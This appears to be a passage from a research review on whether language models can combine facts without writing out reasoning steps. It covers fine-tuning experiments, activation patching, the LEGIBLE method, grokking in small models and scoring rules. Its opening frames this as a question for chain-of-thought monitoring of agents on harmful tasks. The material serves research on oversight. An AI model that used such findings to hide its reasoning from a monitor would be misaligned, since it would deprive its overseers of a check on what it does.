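Balesni and colleagues conclude that researchers should test oversight more directly, by giving agents harmful tasks while another model monitors their chain of thought. Such tests would include searching for relevant facts, which trivia questions leave out. A commenter on their post objected that simple experiments are still valuable, because a clear result like the reversal curse can show how language models learn differently from people. One of the researchers agreed, writing that they had expected to find a similar curse and may have drawn too strong a lesson from not finding one.

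## Why a fine-tuned fact can be stated but not used

Llama 3 8B could state what it had learned about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Russ, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it failed most two-hop questions about Nadia and did no better than chance on those about Russ.

### The bridge as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from how the model represents the bridge entity. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training rewards it for producing the word "Hay", so the name is an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, the name is in the question, so it is an input. The two-hop question, which asks where Russ's spouse was born, never mentions Hay, so the model has to retrieve Hay as the output of one lookup and use the same internal representation as the input to the next. A hidden state that makes "Hay" a likely next word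 may be useless to layers that learned to find a birthplace from the written name.

This mismatch would explain why CoT helps, because once the model writes "Hay", it can read the name as ordinary input. It would also explain why a shared document helps, because the model can learn to go straight from Russ to Showing without the bridge. The semi-synthetic result fits this explanation less well. Scala also appeared only as an output during fine-tuning, so the model should have failed the questions about Nadia, but it failed only some of them.

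Balesni and colleagues speculated about this idea but did not test it. If they are right, their logit-lens loss may have trained the model in the wrong direction, because it favored hidden states that made the bridge entity a likely output.

### Finding the layers that use the bridge

Zhiyun Shi tested a version of this idea on edited facts in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026). Most of the questions come from MQuAKE, a benchmark that changes real facts and tests models on the consequences. One edit makes the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. The model trains on a sentence stating this and six paraphrases, and then has to name the official language of her country of citizenship.

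Shi separated questions like the Lipnitskaya one from those in which the edited fact is the last hop. In last-hop questions, the answer is the word that fine-tuning trained the model to say. Models with ordinary fine-tuning answer 81% to 89% of these correctly, but only about 30% of the other kind. The benchmark's usual score combines the two, and Qwen2.5 scored 71% because 241 of its 300 two-hop cases were last-hop questions. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that models can reason quite well with fine-tuned facts.

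The main experiment used 213 questions of the harder kind and three models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. They could already recall 86% to 91% of the second-hop facts.

Shi first had to find where in the network the second hop uses the bridge, using unedited models and real facts. In the prompt "The official language of the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya is", for example, Shi took the same model's hidden state for "Russia" in the sentence "This is about Russia" and substituted it at the last token of the phrase that describes the country, trying one layer at a time.

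Qwen2.5 answered 6% of these questions correctly without the replacement. Replacing the state anywhere from layer 2 to layer 10 raised this to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the prompt named the country. Replacing it in late layers did not help. The second hop therefore starts to use the bridge well before the end of the network, and cannot use a bridge that only becomes available in late layers.

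Shi tested where this use ends by taking questions the model answered correctly and blocking all later tokens from drawing on the bridge's position from a given layer onward. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, 86% of the answers stayed correct when the block began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24, so by layer 24 the later tokens already had the information they needed from that position in nearly every case.

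A cut from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers. In the other cases, the answer did not depend on that position. The model may have used the other tokens of the person's name, or it may have reached the answer through a shortcut, which is always possible with real facts.

### The wrong entity in the bridge's place

Shi then compared the bridge's hidden state in each test question with the original model's state for the new entity. Shi squared the distance between them and divided it by the squared length of the new entity's state, so identical states score 0. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median score rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the bridge's state had moved slightly away from the new entity's. The share of questions in which it was closer to the new entity's state than to the old one's rose from 23% to only 38%.

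A model that answers "Latvia" when asked for Lipnitskaya's citizenship usually still uses an internal representation closer to Russia when it looks up the official language. Some wrong answers are consistent with this. For example, after an edit that moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, the fine-tuned model gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. In other cases it gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Latvia" when asked for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship.

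These comparisons show only correlation, so Shi also patched the fine-tuned models, replacing only the hidden state at the bridge's position with the original model's state for the new entity. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% on Qwen2.5, where the ranges cover several training methods. It reached 35–45% on Llama 3 and 45–51% on Qwen3. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the network.

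With the same wording, the unedited models answered 51%, 43% and 45% of the original questions. The patch brought the fine-tuned models roughly to the level the unedited models reach with facts from pretraining. The same patch in the unedited Qwen2.5 gave 68%, so at least on that model, it did not undo all the damage.

### Training the bridge as an input

If the bridge's hidden state is the problem, training can target it directly. Shi's method, called LEGIBLE, minimises

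L = L_LM + w · (L_read + L_keep)

with

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here s is the subject of the fact (Lipnitskaya), o is the new entity (Latvia), and d(s) is a phrase describing the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". The vector h_t(d(s)) is the hidden state at the end of that phrase, at layer t of the model being trained. The target, e_t(o), is the original model's state for "Latvia" in "This is about Latvia" at the same layer. L_read is the distance described above, which is zero when the two states are the same.

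L_LM is the ordinary loss on the new sentence and its paraphrases. L_keep has the same form as L_read, but it preserves the original bridge for three other subjects, so that the edit doesn't make the model treat every subject as Latvian. The weight w is 3, and t is the layer where the model stops using the bridge. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

| Accuracy on the 213 questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
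|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| With practice in reasoning (CaKE) | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| With the logit-lens loss | 29% | 26% | 30% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

CaKE, an earlier method, adds practice questions, written by another language model, in which the new fact is one step of a longer argument. It made no clear difference here, which is evidence against the view that the models merely lacked practice in reasoning with the fact. The margin of error on the 71% is about 6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and the gain remains under stricter scoring.

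The added loss trains the model to turn a description into a usable bridge, which is the step that latent reasoning needs. The 71% therefore shows how well the second hop works when the model has been trained specifically on the first, which ordinary pretraining does not do. Comparing the top and bottom rows does not show that models reason better with new facts than with old ones.

Shi also ran the most direct test of the output-and-input idea, changing only the target in LEGIBLE. With a target that pointed towards saying "Latvia", accuracy on the three models was 22% to 23%. With the word's vector as it enters the first layer, accuracy was 25% to 27%. The bridge therefore has to resemble an input that the network has already processed through many layers. Balesni and colleagues' embedding loss used the unprocessed vector, which may be one reason it failed.

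Shi also tested a target hidden state from a prompt that gives a name once and stops just before repeating it, where the model outputs the name next 99% to 100% of the time. This target gave 67%, 50% and 49%, so the same state can serve as both output and input. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently doesn't have to produce such a state, because its loss falls as soon as the model outputs the right word.

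Shi also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on true facts it already knew. Training changed only how the facts were stored, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on the original two-hop questions from 54% to 46%, while LEGIBLE raised it to 67%.

### How much of the failure came from the teaching

LEGIBLE also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Balesni and colleagues' semi-synthetic questions from 17% to 49%. The ceiling was 67%, measured by naming the real entity in the question. Shi also tested the model on these questions before it had learned anything about the fictional people, and it got 8% right, so guesses and hints from names account for a good part of the 17%.

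If the model scores 67% whenever it finds the bridge and 8% whenever it does not, then it found the bridge in about 15% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and about 69% with LEGIBLE. Qwen2.5 scored 9% before training, 11% after ordinary fine-tuning and 41% with LEGIBLE, with a ceiling of 66%. By the same calculation, it found the bridge in about 4% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and about 56% with LEGIBLE.

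A tester who used ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 would have reported almost no latent reasoning. The model, the questions and the second-hop facts were the same in both conditions, so most of that failure came from how the fact was taught. A low score on fine-tuned facts therefore reflects the teaching method as well as the model's ability. Patching can help separate the two, because if patching in the correct bridge entity restores the answer, the second hop was already working.

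All of these tests use bridges the model had already learned, such as Latvia or Scala. LEGIBLE has no target for an invented bridge like Hay, so Shi's results do not explain the complete failure on entirely invented chains.

To adapt the patching test to this case, an experimenter could take a model that has learned both facts, record its hidden state for "Hay" in the question "In which city was Hay born?", and patch that state into the question about Russ's spouse. If the model then answered "Showing", the mismatch would explain this failure too. If it did not, something would also be wrong with the second hop.

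### What pretraining has to supply

Feng and colleagues focus on components that a model needs in order to use a new fact but that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, which they call extractive structures. When a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, a few components store the new association. To name the language of John Doe's city, the model also needs earlier components to produce a representation of John Doe that triggers the association, and later ones to turn Tokyo into Japanese.

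They propose that a model builds such structures in pretraining when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. It can memorise the consequence or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If the consequence comes first, the model has no stored fact to derive it from, so the order of the training data should matter.

To test this, Feng and colleagues assigned a random animal to each city and made up two verbs. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on facts and consequences about one group of people, then taught them only the "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the "wug" consequences. OLMo 7B did well on the new people if the facts had come before the consequences or were mixed in with them. It did much worse if all the consequences had come first, even though it had learned the same sentences.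 It still improved a little, which they attribute to another mechanism they have not identified.

In a second experiment, the researchers took the change in weights from the stage when a model learned the consequences and added it to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The correct new animal rose from an average rank of 9.13 to 1.13 among the options, where 0 is the top. Weights from a model trained on the consequences alone brought it only to 8.38. The first change in weights must have contained a general step from city to animal, along with some memorised answers.

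This may explain why one real fact makes such a difference. The new people in the "dax" test were linked to cities that had already appeared in consequences, and Scala presumably appeared in consequences during pretraining. Hay appears in none, so nothing has trained the later layers to go from a silently retrieved Hay to Showing. Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure in a small model trained from scratch. The lower layers produced the right bridge, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn it into an output and did not use it to look up another fact.

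On this account, the fault lies after the bridge, whereas Shi places it in the bridge. The two accounts are compatible, because Shi's second hops were facts from pretraining and Zhang's were unpractised. A chain made entirely of invented facts could have both faults.

Feng and colleagues' own results rule out the strictest version of this account, in which a model must practise every second-hop fact before it can use it silently. Their models could also use a new fact, such as that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, as the second hop when the first hop was a real fact about a temple in Tokyo. In both their successes and Shi's, the model knew the bridge from pretraining.

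A cleaner test would be to teach the model two new facts about a real bridge entity. Shi's benchmark includes such cases, and LEGIBLE got 85% to 89% of them right. But each copy of the model was trained on the facts of a single case, and the answer was among the few words it had just learned to output. These scores are therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

Feng and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers and Shi's test of AlphaEdit both suggest that early layers serve the first hop and late layers the second. AlphaEdit, an editing method that writes a new fact into early layers, scored 46% to 53% on the 213 questions without any loss on the bridge, but only 6% to 12% when the new fact was the second hop.

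Results on ordinary fine-tuning seem to conflict. Fine-tuned models ranked the correct answer first essentially every time in Feng and colleagues' first-hop test, but usually failed in Shi's tests. Much of the difference probably comes from how success was measured. A model can rank Japanese above the other languages on a list and still answer "Tokyo" when it can answer freely. Feng and colleagues also focused on the learning rates at which generalisation was most reliable. Fine-tuning may often leave a usable trace of a fact that is too weak to determine the model's answer.

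Facts from pretraining also differ in how usable they are. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. The test fine-tunes a model on an arbitrary link, such as Paris to "crab", and checks whether the model extends it to Munich. Recall predicted the result less well than how easily a simple linear function could read the fact from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. The test involves a looser kind of inference than a two-hop question, but the finding is another reason not to assume that a model can use a fact because it can state it.

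### When both facts are new

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models pairs of real but obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models had known at most 6% of these facts beforehand, which made the test closer to one that uses wholly invented facts. For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to name the drug that targets proteins expressed in the embryo. Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97% to 100% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of these questions.

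The same models scored 77% to 98% when asked instead which protein carries both of two drugs. The answer to that question is the word the models had learned to give for each drug separately. As in Shi's experiments, models did well when they could repeat a trained answer.

Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state of the question's subject ("embryo") from one layer to another within the same question. This adds no information, yet Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 12% to 50%. Copying from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. The researchers conclude that the model has stored the fact, but not where its middle layers can use it.

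The size of that gain is misleading, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 28 layers has 784 pairs. The control, which inserted the state of an unrelated subject and reached 19%, had only one try per layer. Luck can't explain the whole gain, since the pairs that worked cluster in the same parts of the network. Qwen2.5 7B answered only 39% of the questions even with chain of thought, so part of the failure had nothing to do with silent reasoning. Some questions may also be ambiguous, because the embryo expresses many proteins.

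In separate runs, Dai and colleagues taught a model only the facts behind one question, and accuracy rose to between 30% and 61%. Guessing could explain some of the rise, because a model that has just learned two answers, only one of them a drug, can easily guess the right one when asked for a drug. The result therefore doesn't establish that models combine facts better when they learn fewer at a time.

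Dai and colleagues agree with Shi that the model has the knowledge in a form or place that the next step cannot use, but they disagree about how to fix this. Dai and colleagues added a loss that pulls the subject's hidden state in a middle layer towards its state in a late layer. This raised accuracy from about 9% to 17% and from 10% to 19% on two Qwen2.5 models, with smaller gains on Llama. When Shi tested the same method on the 213 questions, accuracy was 23%, 11% and 25%, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on all three models.

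The different tasks may explain some of this, because Shi's second hops were already known and Dai's were new. Dai and colleagues' pilot runs also raise doubts about their explanation. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 16%, compared with 10% for ordinary fine-tuning. If both directions help about equally, the benefit may not come from moving knowledge out of late layers.

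One study appears to contradict the finding that models cannot combine two invented facts. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had Qwen2.5 1.5B memorise 100 facts of the form "A is the mother of B". They then trained it for 15 epochs (passes through the data) on these facts and 100 others of the form "B is educated at C". No training text contained both A and C. When asked where A's child was educated, the model was right 14% of the time without the initial memorisation and 36% after 20 epochs of it.

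Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper memorisation gives the model a firmer base for reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning runs, in which two-hop accuracy stayed flat once the models had memorised the facts. The improvement in Wu and colleagues' experiment was also sudden, with accuracy still at 14% after 5, 10 and 15 epochs of memorisation and jumping only at 20.

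The scoring leaves room for other explanations, because the model could write up to 50 tokens and an answer counted if the right university appeared anywhere in them. The model could have named the child first or listed several universities. When it had to choose from 100 options, accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 epochs. If the last five epochs had taught the model to combine the facts, this score should have risen as well.

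Even 16% is far above the 1% expected from random choice, but the model could have picked the right university because the name was familiar, without working out who A's child was. It had just trained on that university, while the wrong options came from a general pool of names. Repeating the test with one-word answers, and with wrong options drawn only from the trained universities, would show whether the model had combined two invented facts.

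## What small models trained on invented data can show

When an experimenter teaches invented facts to Llama 3, nobody knows exactly what the model had already learned in pretraining. Training a small model from scratch on only invented facts removes that uncertainty. The experimenter knows every training example, so they can detect any memorised answer or co-occurrence, and they can choose which facts the model is trained to combine. Small models also need little enough compute that the experimenter can change one factor and train again. Karmim and colleagues pretrained theirs in about eight hours on four graphics processors.

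The drawback of these models is that they are unrealistic. They have at most several hundred million parameters and are trained only on short, uniform statements, often in an artificial language of codes.

### Memorising first, combining later

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the experiment that most later studies adapt. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, 40,000 in all. A fact consists of three codes, such as e17, r4, e902, and the model has to supply the last one. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-type transformer on all 40,000 facts, and also on two-hop facts built from 95% of them. The other 5% never appeared in a two-hop example.

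After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised the two-hop answers in its training data almost perfectly, but it had never answered more than 9% of new two-hop questions about the practised facts correctly. With further training, accuracy on these new questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. This took around 50 times as many steps as the memorising. Anyone who had stopped when the training score levelled off would have concluded that such a model cannot learn to combine facts. On questions about the set-aside facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

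The length of the delay depends on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in training. At a ratio of 18, the model answered 97% of the new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not change the delay. Very long training is therefore unnecessary if the training data contains enough different combinations of facts.

Wang and colleagues explain this by counting what the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, their training set contains 38,000 practised single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, so a model that memorises everything stores 311,600 items. A model that combines facts stores at most 76,000: the single facts in its lower layers, and a second copy in its upper layers of those it uses as second hops. Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero throughout training, gradually favours the solution that stores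 fewer items.

By the same count, combining saves nothing in the case of Russ, Hay and Showing. For each demonstrated couple, the model stores two single facts and a third item, which is the two-hop answer if it memorises or a second copy of the birthplace if it combines. The ratio in that training set was 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues, citing the 2024 experiments, put the minimum for grokking at about 5.4. A small model would probably have memorised Balesni and colleagues' examples too, so Llama 3's failure may reflect the training set more than any limit of the model.

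Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age, and this ability did extend to facts that had never appeared in a comparison. The model can look up both ages in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers far more reliably than it could use their sum to look up an element.

### Which hop needs the practice

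A fact is practised if it appeared in two-hop training examples and unpractised if the model saw it only on its own. The set-aside test combined two unpractised facts, so it could not show which one caused the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used four test sets to vary separately whether each hop relied on a practised or an unpractised fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) adopted the same division. The names of the test sets use I ("in-distribution") for practised facts and O ("out-of-distribution") for unpractised ones.

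| Test set | First hop | Second hop | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | 100% |
| OI | Unpractised | Practised | Above 80%, but only late in training |
| IO | Practised | Unpractised | Near zero |
| OO | Unpractised | Unpractised | Near zero |

The model had learned all the single facts in every row, and its success depended on whether training had used the second fact as a second hop. When Ye and colleagues removed certain facts as second hops from training but kept them as first hops, the model failed every kind of question that needed them as second hops. The more often a fact had appeared as a second hop, the earlier in training the model could use it in new questions.

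Llama 3's partial success with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen fits the OI row if pretraining gave the model practice with Scala. Russ, Hay and Showing belong in the OO row. The pattern also implies that the reverse order, a real first hop followed by an invented second one, should fail.

That prediction holds only as a tendency for large models. They did worse when the new fact was the second hop, but Feng and colleagues' OLMo 7B and the editing method AlphaEdit both had some success in that order, so the near-zero result does not apply to all transformers.

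Even the success on first hops may depend on the format. In the artificial language, a two-hop question is a sequence such as e1, r1, r2, and the single fact begins with the same two codes. Because a transformer reads from left to right, its hidden state at r1 is identical in both cases, so training on the single fact directly trains the first hop. Ye and colleagues therefore call the success in the OI row illusory. That seems too harsh, since the model still has to use the bridge to find an answer it has never seen paired with the question. But their explanation suggests that the result might not carry over to other wordings.

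Johnston and colleagues' models, by contrast, needed practice with the first hop as well. The researchers showed this with seven held-out sets, each removing a different component of the two-hop questions. The questions used English templates such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?" When a single fact is written as an English question, the answer comes after the question mark, so nothing forces the model to have the bridge ready at the word "mother". That could explain the conflict, as could the models' very small size. The share of unpractised facts may also matter, since Ye and colleagues saw success on unpractised first hops when 20% of the facts were unpractised, but not when half were.

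### Two copies of every fact

Zhang and colleagues attribute the second-hop failure to later layers that have learned to output answers but not to look up facts. By layer 5 of 8, the model has retrieved the answer to a single-fact question. Preventing the later layers from drawing on earlier tokens hardly affected accuracy on single-fact questions, but it reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero.

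To test this explanation, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presenting each fact as a pair of hidden states instead of codes. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially, even though they added no two-hop examples with those facts. They then built a looped model, whose top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that the upper layers can also use what the lower layers learn. It answered 97% of the IO questions and 84% of the OO questions correctly. On real facts from Wikidata, a looped model scored 79% and 66%. A model with this architecture might depend less on writing down its steps.

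Johnston and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much information a model stores. For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, there are 17,000 single facts. A model that could use the same stored fact in either hop would have to learn only those 17,000. A model that needs a separate copy for each hop would have to learn 34,000, and one that memorises every two-hop answer would have to learn 289,000.

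The researchers trained models of many sizes and used their losses to estimate, under each of the three assumptions, how many bits each model had stored. They compared these estimates with the expected capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. The assumption of two copies fitted best without CoT, while the results with CoT were closer to one copy.

The measurement is indirect. The researchers' models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and the two-hop curves bent in ways the simple theory doesn't explain. The models' failures on held-out facts also point to two copies, which strengthens the evidence. Linear probes, which try to read the bridge from hidden states, showed no clear difference between models that combined facts and models that memorised.

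Some of the models kept memorising two-hop answers even though combining single facts would have worked better. This happened when each person had only four relations and training included ten two-hop questions for each single fact. The models used their limited capacity on two-hop answers and learned almost none of the single facts they would have needed to combine. A network that fails to combine facts is therefore not necessarily too small to do it.

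### Longer chains need much more data

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the experiment to three and four hops. Their larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations, with questions worded in English, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" They trained GPT-2 from scratch on all the single facts and on different numbers of multi-hop questions, then tested it on new combinations.

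| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | With easier questions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100,000 |

With enough data, the model reached 100% accuracy even on four-hop questions, but with half as many of those questions, its accuracy was 6%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of hops. The increase is clearly large, but the evidence for the exact rate is thin, because they tried only a few amounts of data and did not look for the minimum for two hops.

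They attribute the increase to the number of possible sequences of relations, which multiplies by 20 with each hop. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. That fits their explanation, but the model could also have learned the two fixed steps as one relation, which would turn a four-hop question into a three-hop one. Teaching two-hop questions before harder ones sharply reduced the data needed (see the last column, which doesn't count the easier questions). Mixing the same questions into one training set helped much less.

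Longer chains also seem to need more layers. Patching showed the model finding the first bridge in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones higher up. The researchers also prove that, for some sets of relations,

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of numerical precision, d the length of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the starting entity does not affect which tokens the model attends to. The bound does grow in proportion to k, but it is far too loose to matter in practice. For a model of GPT-2's dimensions with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy it for a chain of a million hops. The patching results are the better evidence.

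### A hundred thousand invented biographies

Karmim and colleagues split 100,000 invented people into two halves and included only the first half in combined facts during pretraining. Two-hop accuracy reached 76% for the first half but never exceeded 2% for the second. When GPT-2 was pretrained on single facts alone, it recalled 97% of the facts about the second half but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions.

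The low score is convincing, even though some of the added text made the model worse at recalling single facts about the second half. When the model could recall both facts behind a question, it still never combined them.

The 76% is harder to interpret because the added text included sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", which state the answer to a two-hop question. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning but do not report keeping the corresponding sentences out of pretraining, so the model may have recalled the answers. That would explain why sentences that also named the friend did not help on their own, and why accuracy stayed at 1% on three-hop questions, whose answers the text never stated.

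One of the paper's breakdowns supports the same conclusion. The model that scored 76% could name only 60% of people's friends, although it would need to identify the friend to work out the answer. This comparison is only suggestive, because the paper also reports 99% overall single-fact accuracy for that model, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown.

If the model was recalling answers, it had no general method that could have transferred to the second half. The design made such a method unlikely anyway. Each person has eight single facts, and two of them, the friend and the enemy, each lead to eight more. That allows 16 two-hop facts per person, a ratio of two-hop to single facts of 2, well below the 5.4 that small models seem to need for grokking. Since nobody in the second half had a friend in the first, the experiment covered only the OO case. It did not test whether the model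 could have answered questions about an unexposed person with an exposed friend, which is the closer parallel to Nadia and Scala.

### Adding a simple task

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) found that a small change to training produces correct two-hop answers. They trained models on single facts, with no two-hop examples, and added the task of repeating each bridge entity's name. In the example of Russ, the model would learn that Russ leads to Hay, that Hay leads to Showing, and that Hay leads to Hay. In the simplest version of the task, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from zero to nearly 100%.

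Their analysis suggests that the models did this without taking two steps. "Russ" and "Hay" both have "Hay" as a correct output, and when two inputs share a correct output, training tends to give them similar scores for other outputs too. "Russ" therefore picks up some of the association between "Hay" and "Showing". The second relation indicates that the answer is a city, so "Showing" gets the highest score. Lin, Chen and Xu proved that this works in a one-layer model too simple to look up one fact after another, and GPT-2 behaved in much the same way.

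This result weakens an argument for using invented facts. Keeping two facts in separate documents prevents the model from reading a direct link between Russ and Showing, but training can still create one from the separate facts. The comparison with shuffled answers would not detect this link, because it leads to the correct city. A better safeguard is to give each person several relations that lead to different cities, so the name alone does not determine the answer. In the study, accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose from one to nine. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy, and the hidden states then looked more like those of a model that retrieves the bridge.

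Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, adapted the repetition task to a dataset with 20 relations that could appear in either hop, but accuracy stayed at zero. They also tried writing each single fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved its entity and relation to the positions that the bridge and the second relation occupy in a two-hop question. The model then learned to answer all the OO questions in a dataset of 200 entities. With 2,000 entities, accuracy rose but had not reached 100% when training ended.

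The placeholder helped only if the practised facts had it too and the training data still included two-hop examples built from those facts. The unpractised facts never appeared in a two-hop example. A model can therefore learn to use a fact as a second hop without practising it directly, if it sees the fact in a suitable position and format alongside facts it does practise. Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model stored a second copy of the unpractised facts in its upper layers.

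### What carries over to large models

A model the size of GPT-2, trained on uniform data, may fail where a large model trained on varied text succeeds. Size has made little difference within the range tested. Yao and colleagues saw the same need for data in models with up to 770 million parameters, and Karmim and colleagues' larger models failed as the small ones did. But the largest Llama 3 has more than 500 times as many parameters as Yao's largest model, so these tests cover a small part of the relevant range.

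The difference in data is probably more important. Ordinary text repeats names, mentions facts in many positions, and often uses one fact to reach another. Small models combined facts better when experimenters added artificial versions of these features to the training data, and large models encounter the natural versions in pretraining. Lin, Chen and Xu argue that pretraining already gives language models something like their repetition task, which may also help explain why Llama 3 partly succeeded with Nadia.

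Small models have advantages in other respects. Karmim and colleagues trained their baseline model on the same 60 million tokens about 650 times, far more often than large models are trained on most of their text. Collections of real facts also contain few combinations. Zhang and colleagues cite a ratio of about 0.5 for a dataset built from Wikipedia, and to get above 5.4 they had to select facts around the 100 best-connected people in Wikidata. Large models still combine some real facts, so either their training text contains many more combinations than such datasets suggest or the threshold does not apply to them.

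The successes of small models are therefore more informative than their failures. If a small transformer combines facts it has never seen together, and the experiment rules out shortcuts, larger transformers can presumably learn to do the same. A failure shows what one training set did not teach, and a change as small as a placeholder can reverse the result. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance on large models, whose knowledge is far richer and probably interacts in other ways. Wang and colleagues argue that solid results in an artificial setting are more valuable than doubtful claims about a realistic one.

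Karmim and colleagues leave open the possibility that natural documents also supply the missing practice without stating any combined facts. A biography of Lennon may mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono without saying who the spouse of the song's performer was. If reading such documents is enough practice, large models have had practice with most well-known people, and the failure on the second half of the invented population is weak evidence about large models. An experimenter could test this by placing some invented people's biographies next to their friends', without stating any combined facts, and then asking about people whose biographies stayed apart from their friends'.

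## How prompting and scoring create or hide success

An experimenter who trains a small model from scratch controls the form of its answers, but a commercial model can reply with a name, a sentence or a page of reasoning. The experimenter therefore has to decide how to ask the question, how much the model may write and what counts as correct. These choices can change a score by 20 percentage points or more.

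### Calculating latent composability

The SOCRATES scores are measurements of latent composability. To calculate it for one model, let K be the two-hop questions for which the model knows both single facts, and let C be the questions in K that it answers correctly without CoT. Let R be the questions to remove, either because the model also gives the right answer when part of the question is missing or because its reply names the bridge entity and so may contain a written step. Then

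latent composability = |C \ R| / |K \ R|

where the bars mean "the number of questions in" and the backslash means "leaving out".

In an invented example, a test has 1,000 questions, and the model knows both facts for 700 of them. It answers 210 of the 700 correctly, but it still gets 90 of those 210 right when the subject is removed, and it names the bridge in another 20.

| Questions counted | Correct | Total | Score |
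|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 210 | 700 | 30% |
| After removing the 90 guessable ones | 120 | 610 | 20% |
| After removing the 20 that name the bridge | 100 | 590 | 17% |

The score falls because every question removed was one the model had answered correctly. Removing wrong answers raises the score. If the model had also named the bridge in 100 of its wrong answers, removing those would leave 100 correct answers out of 490, or 20%. The rule can therefore favour a model that writes out its reasoning on hard questions, because those questions are dropped from its test. Counting such replies as failures gives 16% (100 out of 610) in both cases, but it penalises a model that could have answered without writing out its reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* takes this harsher approach and marks any reply that contains reasoning as wrong.

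Comparing models is harder, since a stronger model usually knows more obscure facts and so is scored on harder questions. Suppose model A knows both facts for 100 easy questions and answers 40 of them correctly. Model B knows both facts for the same 100 questions and for 300 harder ones, and it correctly answers 50 of the easy questions and 45 of the harder ones. B scores 24% (95 out of 400) and A scores 40%, although B did better on the 100 questions they share.

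The comparative version of the measure uses only questions whose single facts all the compared models know. If K_all is the set of those questions, the score of model i is

|(C_i ∩ K_all) \ R_i| / |K_all \ R_i|

where ∩ means "questions in both sets". With nothing to remove, A now scores 40% and B 50%. The result depends on which models take part, because one weak model can shrink the shared set to famous people and places, where shortcuts are most common.

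### Written steps in a test that forbids them

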